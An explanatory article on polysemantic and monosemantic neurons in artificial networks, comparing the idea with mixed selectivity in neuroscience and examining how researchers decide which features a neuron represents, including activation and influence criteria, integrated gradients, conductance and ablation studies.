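# Polysemantic and monosemantic neurons, and their relation to mixed selectivity

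## Neurons, features and where the two words come from

An artificial neural network consists of many simple numerical units, called neurons, which together turn an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output such as a label or a next word. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to a single recognisable property of the input, such as a curved edge at a particular angle, and polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated properties. One image classifier, for example, has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for brain cells that respond to several variables, and Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) state in a footnote to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that this is the neuroscientific name for polysemanticity. Whether they are right depends on how each term is defined, which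 is not fully settled in the literature.

The distinction between monosemantic and polysemantic neurons matters to anyone trying to understand a network one neuron at a time. A connection between two neurons with one meaning each is easy to interpret (wheels are evidence for a car), but a connection between neurons with many meanings has no such simple interpretation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron with five meanings that connects to another neuron with five meanings, which is effectively 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

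### What an artificial neuron computes

A neuron receives a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ. These are either raw input, such as the brightness of pixels, or the outputs of neurons in the layer before. The neuron multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero:

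a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network does its task well. Nothing in ordinary training rewards a neuron for being understandable to people.

An invented neuron might have three inputs, which measure how strongly an image shows wheels, car windows and fur, with weights of 2, 1 and −3 and a bias of −1. An image with wheels at 0.8, windows at 0.6 and no fur gives 1.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 1.2, so the activation is 1.2. Adding fur at 0.5 lowers the total by 1.5 to −0.3, which ReLU turns into 0. Windows alone at 0.6 give 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the activation is again 0. The bias therefore works as a threshold, and the neuron is on only when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 1. Black and colleagues describe this geometrically. Each neuron divides the space of possible inputs with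 a flat boundary, whose tilt depends on the weights and whose position depends on the bias. The neuron outputs a graded signal on one side of the boundary and zero everywhere on the other.

Many language models replace ReLU with a smoother curve such as GELU, which changes the arithmetic slightly but hardly affects the definitions. Image networks usually apply one set of weights at every position in the picture, so each set yields a grid of activations, called a channel. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes a neuron at one position from the whole channel, but most of its pictures are for channels, and it still describes what "a neuron" responds to. The distinction matters little here, since all positions in a channel share their weights and so respond to the same things in different places.

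### Firing rates, selectivity and tuning

A brain cell sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, rather than a single output number. Experimenters count the spikes over a short window to get a firing rate, so 12 spikes in 0.4 seconds is a rate of 30 per second. The count varies somewhat each time the same stimulus is shown, so they usually average over repeated trials. Like a ReLU activation, a firing rate cannot fall below zero. But many brain cells, unlike most idle artificial neurons, keep firing at a low rate when nothing relevant is present. For these cells, a response is an increase or decrease from that resting rate.

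A cell is selective if its firing rate differs reliably between stimuli. It is tuned to a quantity if its rate varies in an orderly way as that quantity changes, and a plot of rate against the quantity is its tuning curve. Suppose a cell in the visual cortex fires at 5 spikes per second for a horizontal bar, 20 for a diagonal bar and 40 for a vertical one. The cell is tuned to orientation, and its preferred orientation is vertical. If a red vertical bar and a green vertical bar both give 40, the cell is not selective for colour, at least between those two. An experimenter who had shown only red bars could not have known that. Claims about selectivity are always relative to the stimuli tested, which matters for any claim that a neuron responds to only one thing.

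Researchers have also applied the method to artificial networks. Olah and colleagues rotated images that activated curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. As an image turned, the activation of one neuron gradually faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active.

### Three uses of the word "feature"

Classifying a neuron as polysemantic or monosemantic requires counting its features, so the classification depends on what a feature is. Researchers use the word "feature" in at least three ways, often within one article.

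In one use, a feature is a property of the input. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning a rule that assigns one number to each input. "Contains a car" is such a rule, giving a high number for a photograph of a car park and zero for one of an empty beach. "Is in French" is another, for text. Such a property exists whether or not any network detects it, so one can ask whether a particular neuron responds to it.

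People also use "feature" for a concept that a person can name. In a comparison of research on brains and on artificial networks, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) define features as "meaningful and interpretable neural representations" and give the Golden Gate Bridge and gender bias as examples. Many properties are also nameable concepts, but some are not. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond when an image has fine detail on one side of a patch and only coarse, blurry variation on the other. This pattern helps show where an object ends and an out-of-focus background begins. Nobody on the team had expected it, and they had to coin a name, "high-low frequency detectors", once they understood the neurons.

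Adversarial examples are a harder case. These are images with changes too small for a person to see that make a network misclassify them. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, report one interpretation, on which the network is using real patterns that mean nothing to people. They conclude that a definition of "feature" should not require a human concept, and propose defining features as the units of a network's representation that can't be broken down into simpler independent factors. This definition requires a way to tell when a unit is simple. Still, they seem right not to require a human concept, because otherwise whether a neuron was monosemantic would depend on the vocabulary of the person looking at it.

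In the remaining use, a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations. This space has one axis per neuron, and a list of all the neurons' activations is a point in it. If a layer has two neurons, and translating a sentence from English into French always adds 3 to the first activation and 4 to the second, then (3, 4) is the feature direction for French in that layer. Both neurons carry part of the feature, so neither is "the French neuron". If the translation added (0, 5) instead, the direction would lie along the second neuron's axis, and the feature could be read from that neuron alone. Olah and colleagues propose that features in networks correspond to directions, a claim they label speculative.

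Even if features are directions, there is reason to study individual neurons, whose axes are only some of the many possible directions. ReLU acts on each neuron's total separately, so the network treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. Bereska and Gavves use the field's usual term for this, saying that the neurons form a privileged basis. The evidence that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert review is mixed. One earlier group had found random directions as meaningful as single neurons, while another had found single neurons interpretable more often. Olah and colleagues' own experience fell in between, with random directions often seeming interpretable, but less often than neurons. Features therefore seem to line up with neurons to some extent, but they don't have to.

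Mixing these uses causes confusion. For example, the glossary of *Zoom In* has an entry for "polysemantic feature". The phrase makes sense if a feature is a direction in a layer, because a direction can respond to several unrelated things, just as a neuron can. It makes little sense if a feature is a property of the input, because a property such as "contains a car" does not respond to anything. From here on, "feature" by itself means a property of the input, while "concept" and "feature direction" stand for the other two uses.

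### Variables and their values

Colour is a variable, and red and blue are two of its values. Shape is another variable, with values such as circle and square. Ordinary talk of what a neuron "responds to" runs the two together, as two invented neurons illustrate:

| Stimulus | Activation of neuron A | Activation of neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 0 |
| Green circle | 0 | 0 |
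| Green square | 0 | 1 |

Neuron A responds to red and to blue, and neuron B responds to red and to squares. Each neuron responds to two features, but A depends on one variable, colour, while B depends on two, colour and shape.

Colour can always be split into separate yes-or-no variables ("is it red?", "is it blue?"), and then A depends on two variables as well. A and B still differ, because a shape with one uniform colour can be both red and square but cannot be both red and blue. The question of what happens when a single shape has both properties therefore arises only for B. The distinction is less clear with photographs, which can contain a red object next to a blue one, so the choice between counting features and counting variables depends partly on the kind of input. The definition of polysemantic in *Zoom In* refers to "multiple unrelated latent variables" (a latent variable is a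 quantity that underlies the input but does not appear in it directly), but cats and cars could equally be described as two values of a single variable, the kind of object in the picture.

### The vocabulary and its history

"Polysemantic" comes from linguistics, by way of the Greek for "many" and "sign". A word is polysemous if it has several *related* meanings. For example, "bank" can mean a financial institution or the building that houses it. Linguists use "homonymy" when one form has unrelated meanings, as with "bear" the animal and "bear" the verb. By this usage, polysemantic neurons are homonymous because their features are unrelated, so the borrowed word fits them imperfectly. "Monosemantic" is closer to the linguistic usage, because a word with a single meaning is monosemous.

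Linguists have found that it is hard to judge whether two meanings are related. The financial "bank" and the river "bank" seem unrelated to most speakers, but both come from the same Germanic root. Dictionary writers have to choose between a word's history and speakers' intuitions, and no test settles every case. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether a neuron is polysemantic, because someone has to judge whether the features it responds to are unrelated, without any etymology as evidence.

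The idea that a single neuron might have a single meaning comes from neuroscience and is much older than the term "monosemantic". According to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, recording from single cells was crucial to forming concepts such as "feature detector". Black and colleagues trace a series of discoveries, from cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving patches, to cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, to cells further along the visual pathway that respond to faces. They connect these discoveries with the neuron doctrine, the view that the way to understand a nervous system is to understand the responses of its individual neurons and their roles in larger circuits.

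Taken to its limit, the view yields the grandmother neuron (neuroscientists usually say "grandmother cell"), which responds to one's grandmother and to nothing else. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) recounts that Jerry Lettvin introduced the name in 1969, after Jerzy Konorski had already predicted "gnostic" neurons for complex stimuli such as faces. Lettvin was telling his students a joke in which a neurosurgeon removes the several thousand cells in a patient's brain that respond to the patient's mother. Many cells in the story respond to the same person, though each responds to nothing else. "Monosemantic" likewise means that a neuron responds to only one thing, whether or not other neurons also respond to it.

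Horace Barlow's 1972 version of the single-neuron doctrine was more moderate than the grandmother-cell joke. According to *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*, Barlow held that perception depends on a fairly small number of active neurons among many silent ones, and that each neuron responds to its own "trigger feature" even when viewing conditions change. Researchers still disagree about whether any cell deserves to be called a grandmother cell. Roy argues that such cells are widespread, counts Barlow among those who accept them, and names several prominent opponents. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, treats the grandmother cell as a failed idea whose failure was useful.

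The main rival view is distributed representation, which Geoffrey Hinton developed for artificial networks in the early 1980s. On this view, a network represents a thing by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Three on-off units can represent three objects if each unit stands for one object. If each pattern stands for an object instead, the same units can represent eight, and each unit is on in four of the eight patterns. The drawback is that when the network is shown two objects at once, their combined activity may match the pattern for a third. It is unsurprising for a unit in a distributed network to respond to unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Paul Smolensky's 1986 work for the point that a network's concepts need not line up with its neurons.

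The modern term came into use after researchers could make pictures of what individual neurons in image classifiers respond to. Black and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Nguyen and others, together with *Feature Visualization* (2017), as perhaps the first to explicitly identify neurons with several unrelated features. *Feature Visualization* does not use the word "polysemantic", but it describes neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas" and suggests that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. *Zoom In* (2020) includes "polysemantic" in its glossary and did much to make the word common. It calls the opposite kind of neuron "pure". By 2022 "monosemantic" was also in use. For example, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) applies it to neurons that correspond to natural features of the input.

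Since then, much of the field has moved from single neurons to feature directions, which researchers look for with sparse autoencoders, secondary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. This move may have gone further than necessary, since Arora and colleagues report that, in language models, the neurons in the layers that follow the formula above are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders provide. However, sparsity here means how few units one needs to account for a computation, and a neuron can be one of those few and still have several meanings.

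## When a neuron counts as representing a feature

Counting the features a neuron represents requires a rule for which ones to include. Few weights in a trained network are exactly zero, so almost every feature has at least a slight effect on almost every neuron. If any effect were enough, nearly every neuron would be polysemantic. Researchers therefore say a neuron represents a feature only when the two have a significant connection, but they don't all mean the same kind of connection.

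### Two criteria

Plettscher's bachelor's thesis, *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, describes two possible criteria for when a neuron represents a feature. The first, here called the activation criterion, is that the neuron's activation is large when the feature is present. The second, here called the influence criterion, is that the feature's presence significantly changes the activation, up or down.

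Plettscher adopts the influence criterion and gives it a formula. Let f = (f₁, …, f_k) list how strongly each feature is present in an input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let m be the function that turns this list into the neuron's input, and let n be the function that turns the neuron's input into its activation. The neuron represents feature i if

|∂n(m(f))/∂fᵢ| > θ for at least one feature vector f

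The partial derivative is the rate at which the activation changes as feature i becomes stronger while all the other features stay fixed. The vertical bars discard the sign, so a decrease counts as much as an equally fast increase. The threshold θ is a positive number that the researcher chooses.

Published papers more often use the language of the activation criterion. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, define a monosemantic neuron as one that activates for exactly one feature. Jermyn and colleagues compare a neuron's activations for different features, ignoring negative values. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, look only at the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most strongly, which they acknowledge may miss features that produce moderate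 activations. Plettscher's formula comes from a student thesis, which carries little authority, but it is exact enough to test. The slope in it is closely related to conductance, a published measure of neuron importance that multiplies a slope of the same kind by another slope.

### One neuron with two counts

Take an invented neuron with four input features and no bias:

a = ReLU(2f₁ + 1.5f₂ − f₃ + 0.05f₄)

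Suppose f₁ is wheels, f₂ is car windows, f₃ is fur, f₄ is blue sky, and θ is 0.5 for both criteria.

| Feature | Activation when it alone is fully present | Slope while the neuron is on | Represented on the activation criterion? | Represented on the influence criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels (f₁) | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Windows (f₂) | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Fur (f₃) | 0 | −1 | No | Yes |
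| Sky (f₄) | 0.05 | 0.05 | No | No |

The neuron represents two features under the activation criterion and three under the influence criterion. The third feature is fur, which can only suppress the neuron. An image with wheels at 0.8 and nothing else gives an activation of 1.6, and adding fur at full strength lowers it to 0.6. Fur alone leaves the neuron at 0, so a search for strongly activating images would not find it.

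The words "for at least one feature vector" matter because all four slopes are zero while the neuron is off. For example, an image that contains only fur leaves the neuron off, and a small change in any feature doesn't turn it on. Fur has an effect only when wheels or windows have already turned the neuron on. If the slope had to exceed θ for every feature vector, this neuron would represent nothing, and neither would any other ReLU neuron that some inputs switch off.

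However, requiring only one vector is very lenient. Consider ReLU(100f − 99.9), a neuron with one input feature. Its activation is zero until f exceeds 0.999 and then rises with a slope of 100, but f can't go above 1, so the activation never exceeds 0.1. By the formula, the neuron represents the feature by a wide margin, even though the feature's presence hardly changes the activation.

One reason to count suppression as representing a feature is that later neurons receive the activation as a number, and a fall of 1 changes their totals as much as a rise of 1 does. Neuroscientists also count a drop below a cell's resting rate as a response, so it would be odd to ignore decreases in artificial neurons. But a negative weight may simply make a neuron better at detecting one thing. If the eyes of furry animals sometimes look like headlights, an engineer building a car detector by hand would give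 fur a negative weight to rule those images out. On the influence criterion, a neuron represents more features the more carefully it excludes such lookalikes, so a good car detector would represent cars, fur and whatever else people mistake for a car. That seems to me the best argument for the activation criterion, though it is weaker than it looks. A polysemantic neuron must represent several *unrelated* features, and one could argue that evidence against a car is related to cars.

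The criteria can also disagree in the opposite direction. A neuron that computes ReLU(3 + 0.05f₄) has an activation of 3.05 when the sky is fully present. This is large, so the neuron represents sky on a literal reading of the activation criterion, even though its activation is 3 without any sky. Comparing the activation with and without the feature fixes this problem. The main remaining disagreement is whether a neuron represents a feature that decreases its activation.

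### The threshold and the scale of the weights

The number of features a neuron represents depends heavily on θ. On the influence criterion, the invented car neuron represents four features if θ is 0.01, three if θ is 0.5, two if θ is 1.2 and one if θ is 1.7. Two researchers who agreed about every weight could therefore disagree about whether the neuron is polysemantic or monosemantic. Plettscher lists the need to pick a threshold by hand as a drawback, and adds that a threshold ignores how far above it a slope lies. Jermyn and colleagues also call the cutoff for their own measure arbitrary.

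An arbitrary threshold might be tolerable if everyone agreed to use the same one. A more serious objection is that the slopes themselves depend on a choice of scale that makes no difference to what the network does. Divide all the neuron's weights by 5:

a′ = ReLU(0.4f₁ + 0.3f₂ − 0.2f₃ + 0.01f₄)

Dividing the input of a ReLU by 5 divides its output by 5, so a′ is one fifth of a. If the neuron's outgoing weights are then multiplied by 5, the next layer receives the same contribution as before, and the network gives the same output for every input. Yet no slope now exceeds 0.5, so the neuron counts as representing no features instead of three. The activation criterion has the same problem, because the largest activation that any one feature produces alone is now 0.4. Multiplying the original incoming weights by 20 instead would give sky a slope of 1, and the neuron would count as representing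 all four features.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires any method of dividing credit for a network's output among its inputs to give identical results for two networks that compute the same function. The paper calls this implementation invariance and justifies it on the grounds that training could settle on either set of weights, for instance because of different starting values. The principle is about inputs and final outputs, so it doesn't strictly apply to a neuron in the middle of a network. But by the same reasoning, whether a neuron represents fur should not depend on which of two equivalent sets of weights training reached.

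One reply is to use relative slopes. Dividing each slope by the neuron's largest gives 1, 0.75, −0.5 and 0.025, both before and after the rescaling. Plettscher's experiments do something similar, using a graded score instead of a yes-or-no threshold. But relative slopes ignore size. If training had shrunk all the weights by a factor of a million, and the next layer had not made up for it, the neuron would contribute practically nothing to the network but would still count as representing the same features. We would have to look at the next layer to distinguish this neuron from one that the next layer amplifies.

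The exact trade of scale between layers depends on ReLU. A GELU neuron's output does not scale in proportion to its input, because the bend in its curve has a fixed size. This makes the scale of its weights less arbitrary, but is no reason to prefer one value of θ to another.

### Features that occur together

The partial derivative of a neuron's activation with respect to a feature describes how the activation changes when that feature changes and the others don't. In photographs, wheels and car windows mostly appear together. The partial derivative for wheels, with windows held fixed, therefore describes images that are rare or don't exist, such as a car that gradually loses its wheels and keeps everything else.

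Suppose that no image in the data contains both fur and any part of a car. Deleting the fur weight would then hardly change the neuron's activation on the data, since fur appears only when the neuron is off or has an activation of at most 0.05. But the formula still counts fur, because at an image with wheels and no fur, the slope for fur is −1. Adding a trace of fur to such an image would lower the activation. Whether the neuron represents fur therefore depends on whether one wants to describe its behaviour on the data or on every input it could receive. The latter matters more to someone worried about unfamiliar inputs.

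The slope for a feature also depends on which other features are held fixed. A neuron that computes ReLU(1.5f₂) responds only to windows, so its slope for wheels is zero. But the same images can also be described by wheels and the surplus of windows over wheels, g = f₂ − f₁. Since f₂ = f₁ + g, the neuron computes ReLU(1.5f₁ + 1.5g), and its slope for wheels at a fixed surplus is 1.5, although neither the neuron nor the images have changed. The influence criterion therefore can't be applied without an agreed list of features. Plettscher meets this requirement by generating artificial data from features that he specifies in advance, but no such list exists for natural images or text.

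Correlation also affects the activation criterion, but by making a neuron appear to represent more features than it does. A neuron that responds only to windows will have a high average activation on images with wheels, because most of those images have windows. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same problem for text. Suppose a researcher is looking for a neuron that represents politicians. If the test compares politicians' names with other people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political will pass. If it compares them with random words, a neuron that responds to any person will pass. The choice of negative examples therefore determines which of several correlated features the neuron appears to represent.

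Intervening on the input helps somewhat. Gupta and Kumar selected ten neurons in an image classifier whose most activating patches fell into separate clusters. In a given image, they replaced the patch that activated a neuron most with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15, relative to the neuron's typical range, while a patch from an unrelated neuron lowered it. This tests the patch's influence while holding the rest of the image fixed, which comparing averages cannot do. However, a patch from the neuron's *other* cluster also lowered the activation. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the neuron represents both clusters, since both came from its 50 most activating patches. Perhaps the new patch clashed with its surroundings. If so, the intervention has the same weakness as the partial derivative, which is that it depends on inputs unlike any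 real image.

### Slopes at a point and averages along a path

Checking a slope at every feature vector is impossible in practice, and a slope at a single vector can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function, F, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, removing x would lower F from 1 to 0, but the slope is zero, which wrongly suggests that x has no effect. Neurons deep in a network can behave this way because signals can level off in earlier layers before reaching them.

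Their remedy, integrated gradients, replaces the slope at one point with an average along a path. One picks a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x. The contribution of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in F. The contributions of all the inputs always add up to the difference between the function's value at the input and its value at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

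In principle, Plettscher's formula detects effects of this sort. If strengthening a feature from 0 to 1 changes the activation by more than θ, then the average slope along the way exceeds θ in size, so the slope must exceed θ in size somewhere. But someone who checks only a few vectors can miss the effect. For networks with nonlinear parts, Plettscher therefore uses integrated gradients. His baseline has every feature at 0, and for each feature in turn he moves from the baseline to a vector where that feature is 1 and the rest are still 0.

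This procedure can miss the features that distinguish the influence criterion. Only one feature changes along each path, so by completeness the result is the activation with that feature alone minus the activation with no features. For the car neuron this gives 2, 1.5, 0 and 0.05. Fur gets zero because the neuron is off along the entire path. The procedure therefore counts two features, as the activation criterion does, although the formula it replaces counts three. A neuron with a positive bias would be on at the baseline, so it would show at least some suppression. Another option is to start from a baseline with wheels fully present. Adding fur then lowers the activation from 2 to 1, so integrated gradients give fur a contribution of −1.

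The problem is even worse for a neuron that responds only to combinations of features. For example, ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are fully present and 0 when either is present alone. By the formula, this neuron represents both features, because its slope with respect to each is 1 once their sum exceeds 1. But it represents neither if we start with all features at zero and turn on one at a time.

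Changing both features together would reveal the effect, but there is more than one reasonable way to divide the credit between them. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients from zero assign the entire value to x₁ because it is the smaller input all along the path. A rival method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be introduced, assigns half to each. They acknowledge that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of a certain kind with several desirable properties, but later papers found counterexamples, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), which proves uniqueness from other sets of assumptions. So there are principled reasons to choose integrated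 gradients, but one must still choose a baseline, and for suppressing features the answer depends on that choice.

### Effects on the neuron and effects on the network

Both criteria concern how a feature relates to a neuron's activation, and neither covers how that activation affects the network's output. If every weight leading out of the car neuron were zero, wheels, windows and fur would still change its activation exactly as before, but deleting the neuron would not change the network's output.

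From here on, a neuron represents a feature if the feature significantly affects its activation, up or down. Any effect on the network's output is a further claim that needs its own evidence. Some researchers would say that a neuron doesn't represent a feature if nothing uses the information, but it seems clearer to keep the two claims separate. Surveys of the field make a similar distinction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well in words. The strongest claims on its scale of claims about features require intervening on the feature and measuring the change in behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also urges caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

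Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced, combines the two links. For a neuron with activation y, an input i and a network output F, it is

Condᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

where the integral again runs along the straight path from a baseline to the input. The factor ∂y/∂xᵢ is the slope of the neuron with respect to the input, as in Plettscher's formula, except that Dhamdhere and colleagues take the slope with respect to raw inputs such as pixels. The factor ∂F/∂y is the slope of the output with respect to the neuron. If either is zero all along the path, the conductance is zero.

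The scaling objection does not apply to this product. Dividing the car neuron's incoming weights by 5 makes ∂y/∂xᵢ five times smaller, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 5 makes ∂F/∂y five times larger, so the conductance stays the same. But whether the neuron counts as representing a feature now depends on which output is considered. The same neuron could have a high conductance for the label "car" and none for the label "teapot".

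The size of an activation is a poor guide to its effect on the output. For each of 100 photographs, Dhamdhere and colleagues picked the ten channels with the highest activation in an Inception image classifier. They removed these channels one at a time and recorded how far the score of the top label fell. The correlation between activation and the fall in score was only 0.07. When they picked and ranked the channels by conductance instead, the correlation was 0.79. The selection may explain part of this contrast, since all the channels in the activation test were already highly active, but among those channels, activation barely predicted which ones mattered most to the prediction.

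### Removing or replacing a neuron's activation

Researchers usually test the link from neuron to output by ablation, which means overriding a neuron's activation, often with zero, and measuring the effect. In 2023, for example, Gurnee and colleagues searched Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, for single neurons whose activations could predict the language of a text. They found some that were active almost only on French. They then fixed one such neuron at 0 for every word and measured the model's loss, i.e. how badly it predicts the next word. This raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, and by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. The loss on text in other languages barely changed.

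Each model has a neuron that responds to French, so the link from feature to neuron looks alike in both. But the percentage increase in loss from ablating that neuron is 40 times larger in the small model. A threshold of 1% would count the neuron in the small model and exclude the one in the large model. The large model has about 44 times as many neurons (roughly 524,000 against 12,000), so plausibly other neurons carry so much of the same information that removing one has little effect. Later layers can also compensate for an ablated part, as earlier researchers observed in other language models. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a neuron does not represent a feature, or even that the network does not use the neuron.

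Zero is also a questionable replacement value, because ablating neurons this way can miss an effect that another intervention reveals. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) reports that setting hundreds of units in a layer to zero often left the output unchanged. For one set of 50 units selected for Spanish grammatical gender, zeroing produced errors in 1% of cases, while shifting the activations to different values produced errors in 49%.

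It can also suggest a connection that isn't there. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting the 12 neurons with the strongest effects to zero lowered the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons changed almost nothing. But when Yavuz instead replaced the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the preference barely changed. The activations were nearly constant across questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. The 27% drop therefore doesn't show that these neurons represent something about the capital in question. As with the invented neuron that is always near 3, the output depends on them having roughly their usual values, but on the questions he tested,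 those values barely depended on which capital was asked about.

This objection applies less to the French neurons, which barely activate outside French text. Setting them to zero gives them roughly the value they would have on text in another language. In general, though, replacing an activation with one from a suitable different input is a better test than zeroing it. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method, explaining that zero may lie outside the range a model normally produces, so performance can drop for reasons unrelated to what the neuron does.

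It is also common to replace a neuron's activation with its average over many inputs. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports an unusually clean test of this kind on a network that fills in number puzzles. Each of 1,000 boards had two cells that could each take only one digit, and the experiment replaced the activation of the neuron or neurons associated with one of these cells. The probability of the correct digit for that cell fell by 0.59, while the score for the other cell's digit rose slightly. General damage to the network can't explain the drop, since the other cell was on the same board and the score for its digit didn't fall.

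Such clean cases may not be typical. Arora and colleagues found that it takes about 100 neurons to control whether Llama 3.1 8B continues a sentence with a singular or a plural verb. A test on any one of them could easily show a small effect, even if that neuron's activation depends strongly on whether the subject is plural.

Yavuz examined how far such groups can shrink. In further experiments with three small models, he used questions that need two steps, such as one whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*. He copied activations into 12 selected neurons from a run on the simpler question about the main character. In 28 of the 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the correct one. He then tried every subset of the 12. In 8 of the 28 cases, copying a single neuron's activation was enough to flip the preference.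 Part of the effect was probably disruption, since activations from unrelated questions also weakened the correct answer considerably, but one neuron still changed the answer by itself in those 8 cases. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the flip. No single neuron was necessary in those cases, so testing only whether the flip could still happen without a given neuron would not have identified any of the 12 as contributing to it.

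## Polysemantic: several unrelated features

A car detector represents both wheels and car windows by any sensible criterion, but hardly anyone would call it polysemantic, because wheels and windows belong to the same thing. Most published definitions therefore require a polysemantic neuron to represent several unrelated features. They rarely explain what "unrelated" means, although whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on it.

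### The published wordings

Olah and colleagues and Black and colleagues both include the word "unrelated" in their definitions of polysemanticity. So do *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) and *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024). *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which presents a method for describing neurons in language models, gives a looser definition. So do the online essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* and AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety.

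| Source | Wording | Must the features be unrelated? |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | "multiple unrelated inputs" | Yes |
| Black and colleagues | "multiple unrelated meanings"; elsewhere "seemingly unrelated things" | Yes, or they must at least seem so |
| Scherlis and colleagues | "multiple unrelated features in the input" | Yes at first, but not in later passages |
| Marshall and Kirchner | "multiple unrelated features"; later "multiple inputs" | Yes at first, but not in later passages |
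| *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* | "multiple, semantically distinct concepts" | No, only distinct |
| *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* | "multiple natural features" | No |
| AISafety.info | "multiple features that can cause it to activate strongly" | No |

The nouns differ too. "Inputs" must mean kinds of input, since two photographs of one car are already two inputs. "Meanings" suggests concepts a person could name. In their abstract, Marshall and Kirchner use the phrase "unrelated network states", which describes a neuron by the patterns of activity it takes part in, without specifying what in the input causes them.

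Scherlis and colleagues drop "unrelated" soon after introducing it, and infer that some neurons are polysemantic from the fact that they represent multiple features. This is harmless in their model, where every feature is a random number independent of the others. Marshall and Kirchner's shortcut matters more because it conflates responding broadly with having unrelated features. They contrast neurons that activate "very selectively to a few inputs", which they call monosemantic coding, with neurons that activate broadly. But a neuron that responds only to a particular breed of cat and a particular model of car has two unrelated features, even though it activates narrowly. A neuron that responds to dog heads of every breed from every angle activates broadly without having unrelated features.

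The glossary by Olah and colleagues is better here because it has a separate word, "multifaceted", for the wider category of features that respond to several different cases, whether or not the cases are related. Their example with related cases is a neuron that responds to dog heads in any pose. Polysemantic neurons are multifaceted neurons whose cases are unrelated.

Scherlis and colleagues also call a feature "polysemantic" if it has to share a dimension of the layer with other features. By this definition, a layer can have polysemantic neurons without having polysemantic features. Suppose a layer of two neurons, before its nonlinear function, stores one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't share a dimension and neither is polysemantic. But each feature affects both neurons, so both neurons are polysemantic if the features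 are unrelated.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The standard example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues report that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Their evidence comes from feature visualization, in which a program starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a chosen neuron's activation. Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it made the neuron more active, whereas photographs alone can't show what caused the activation.

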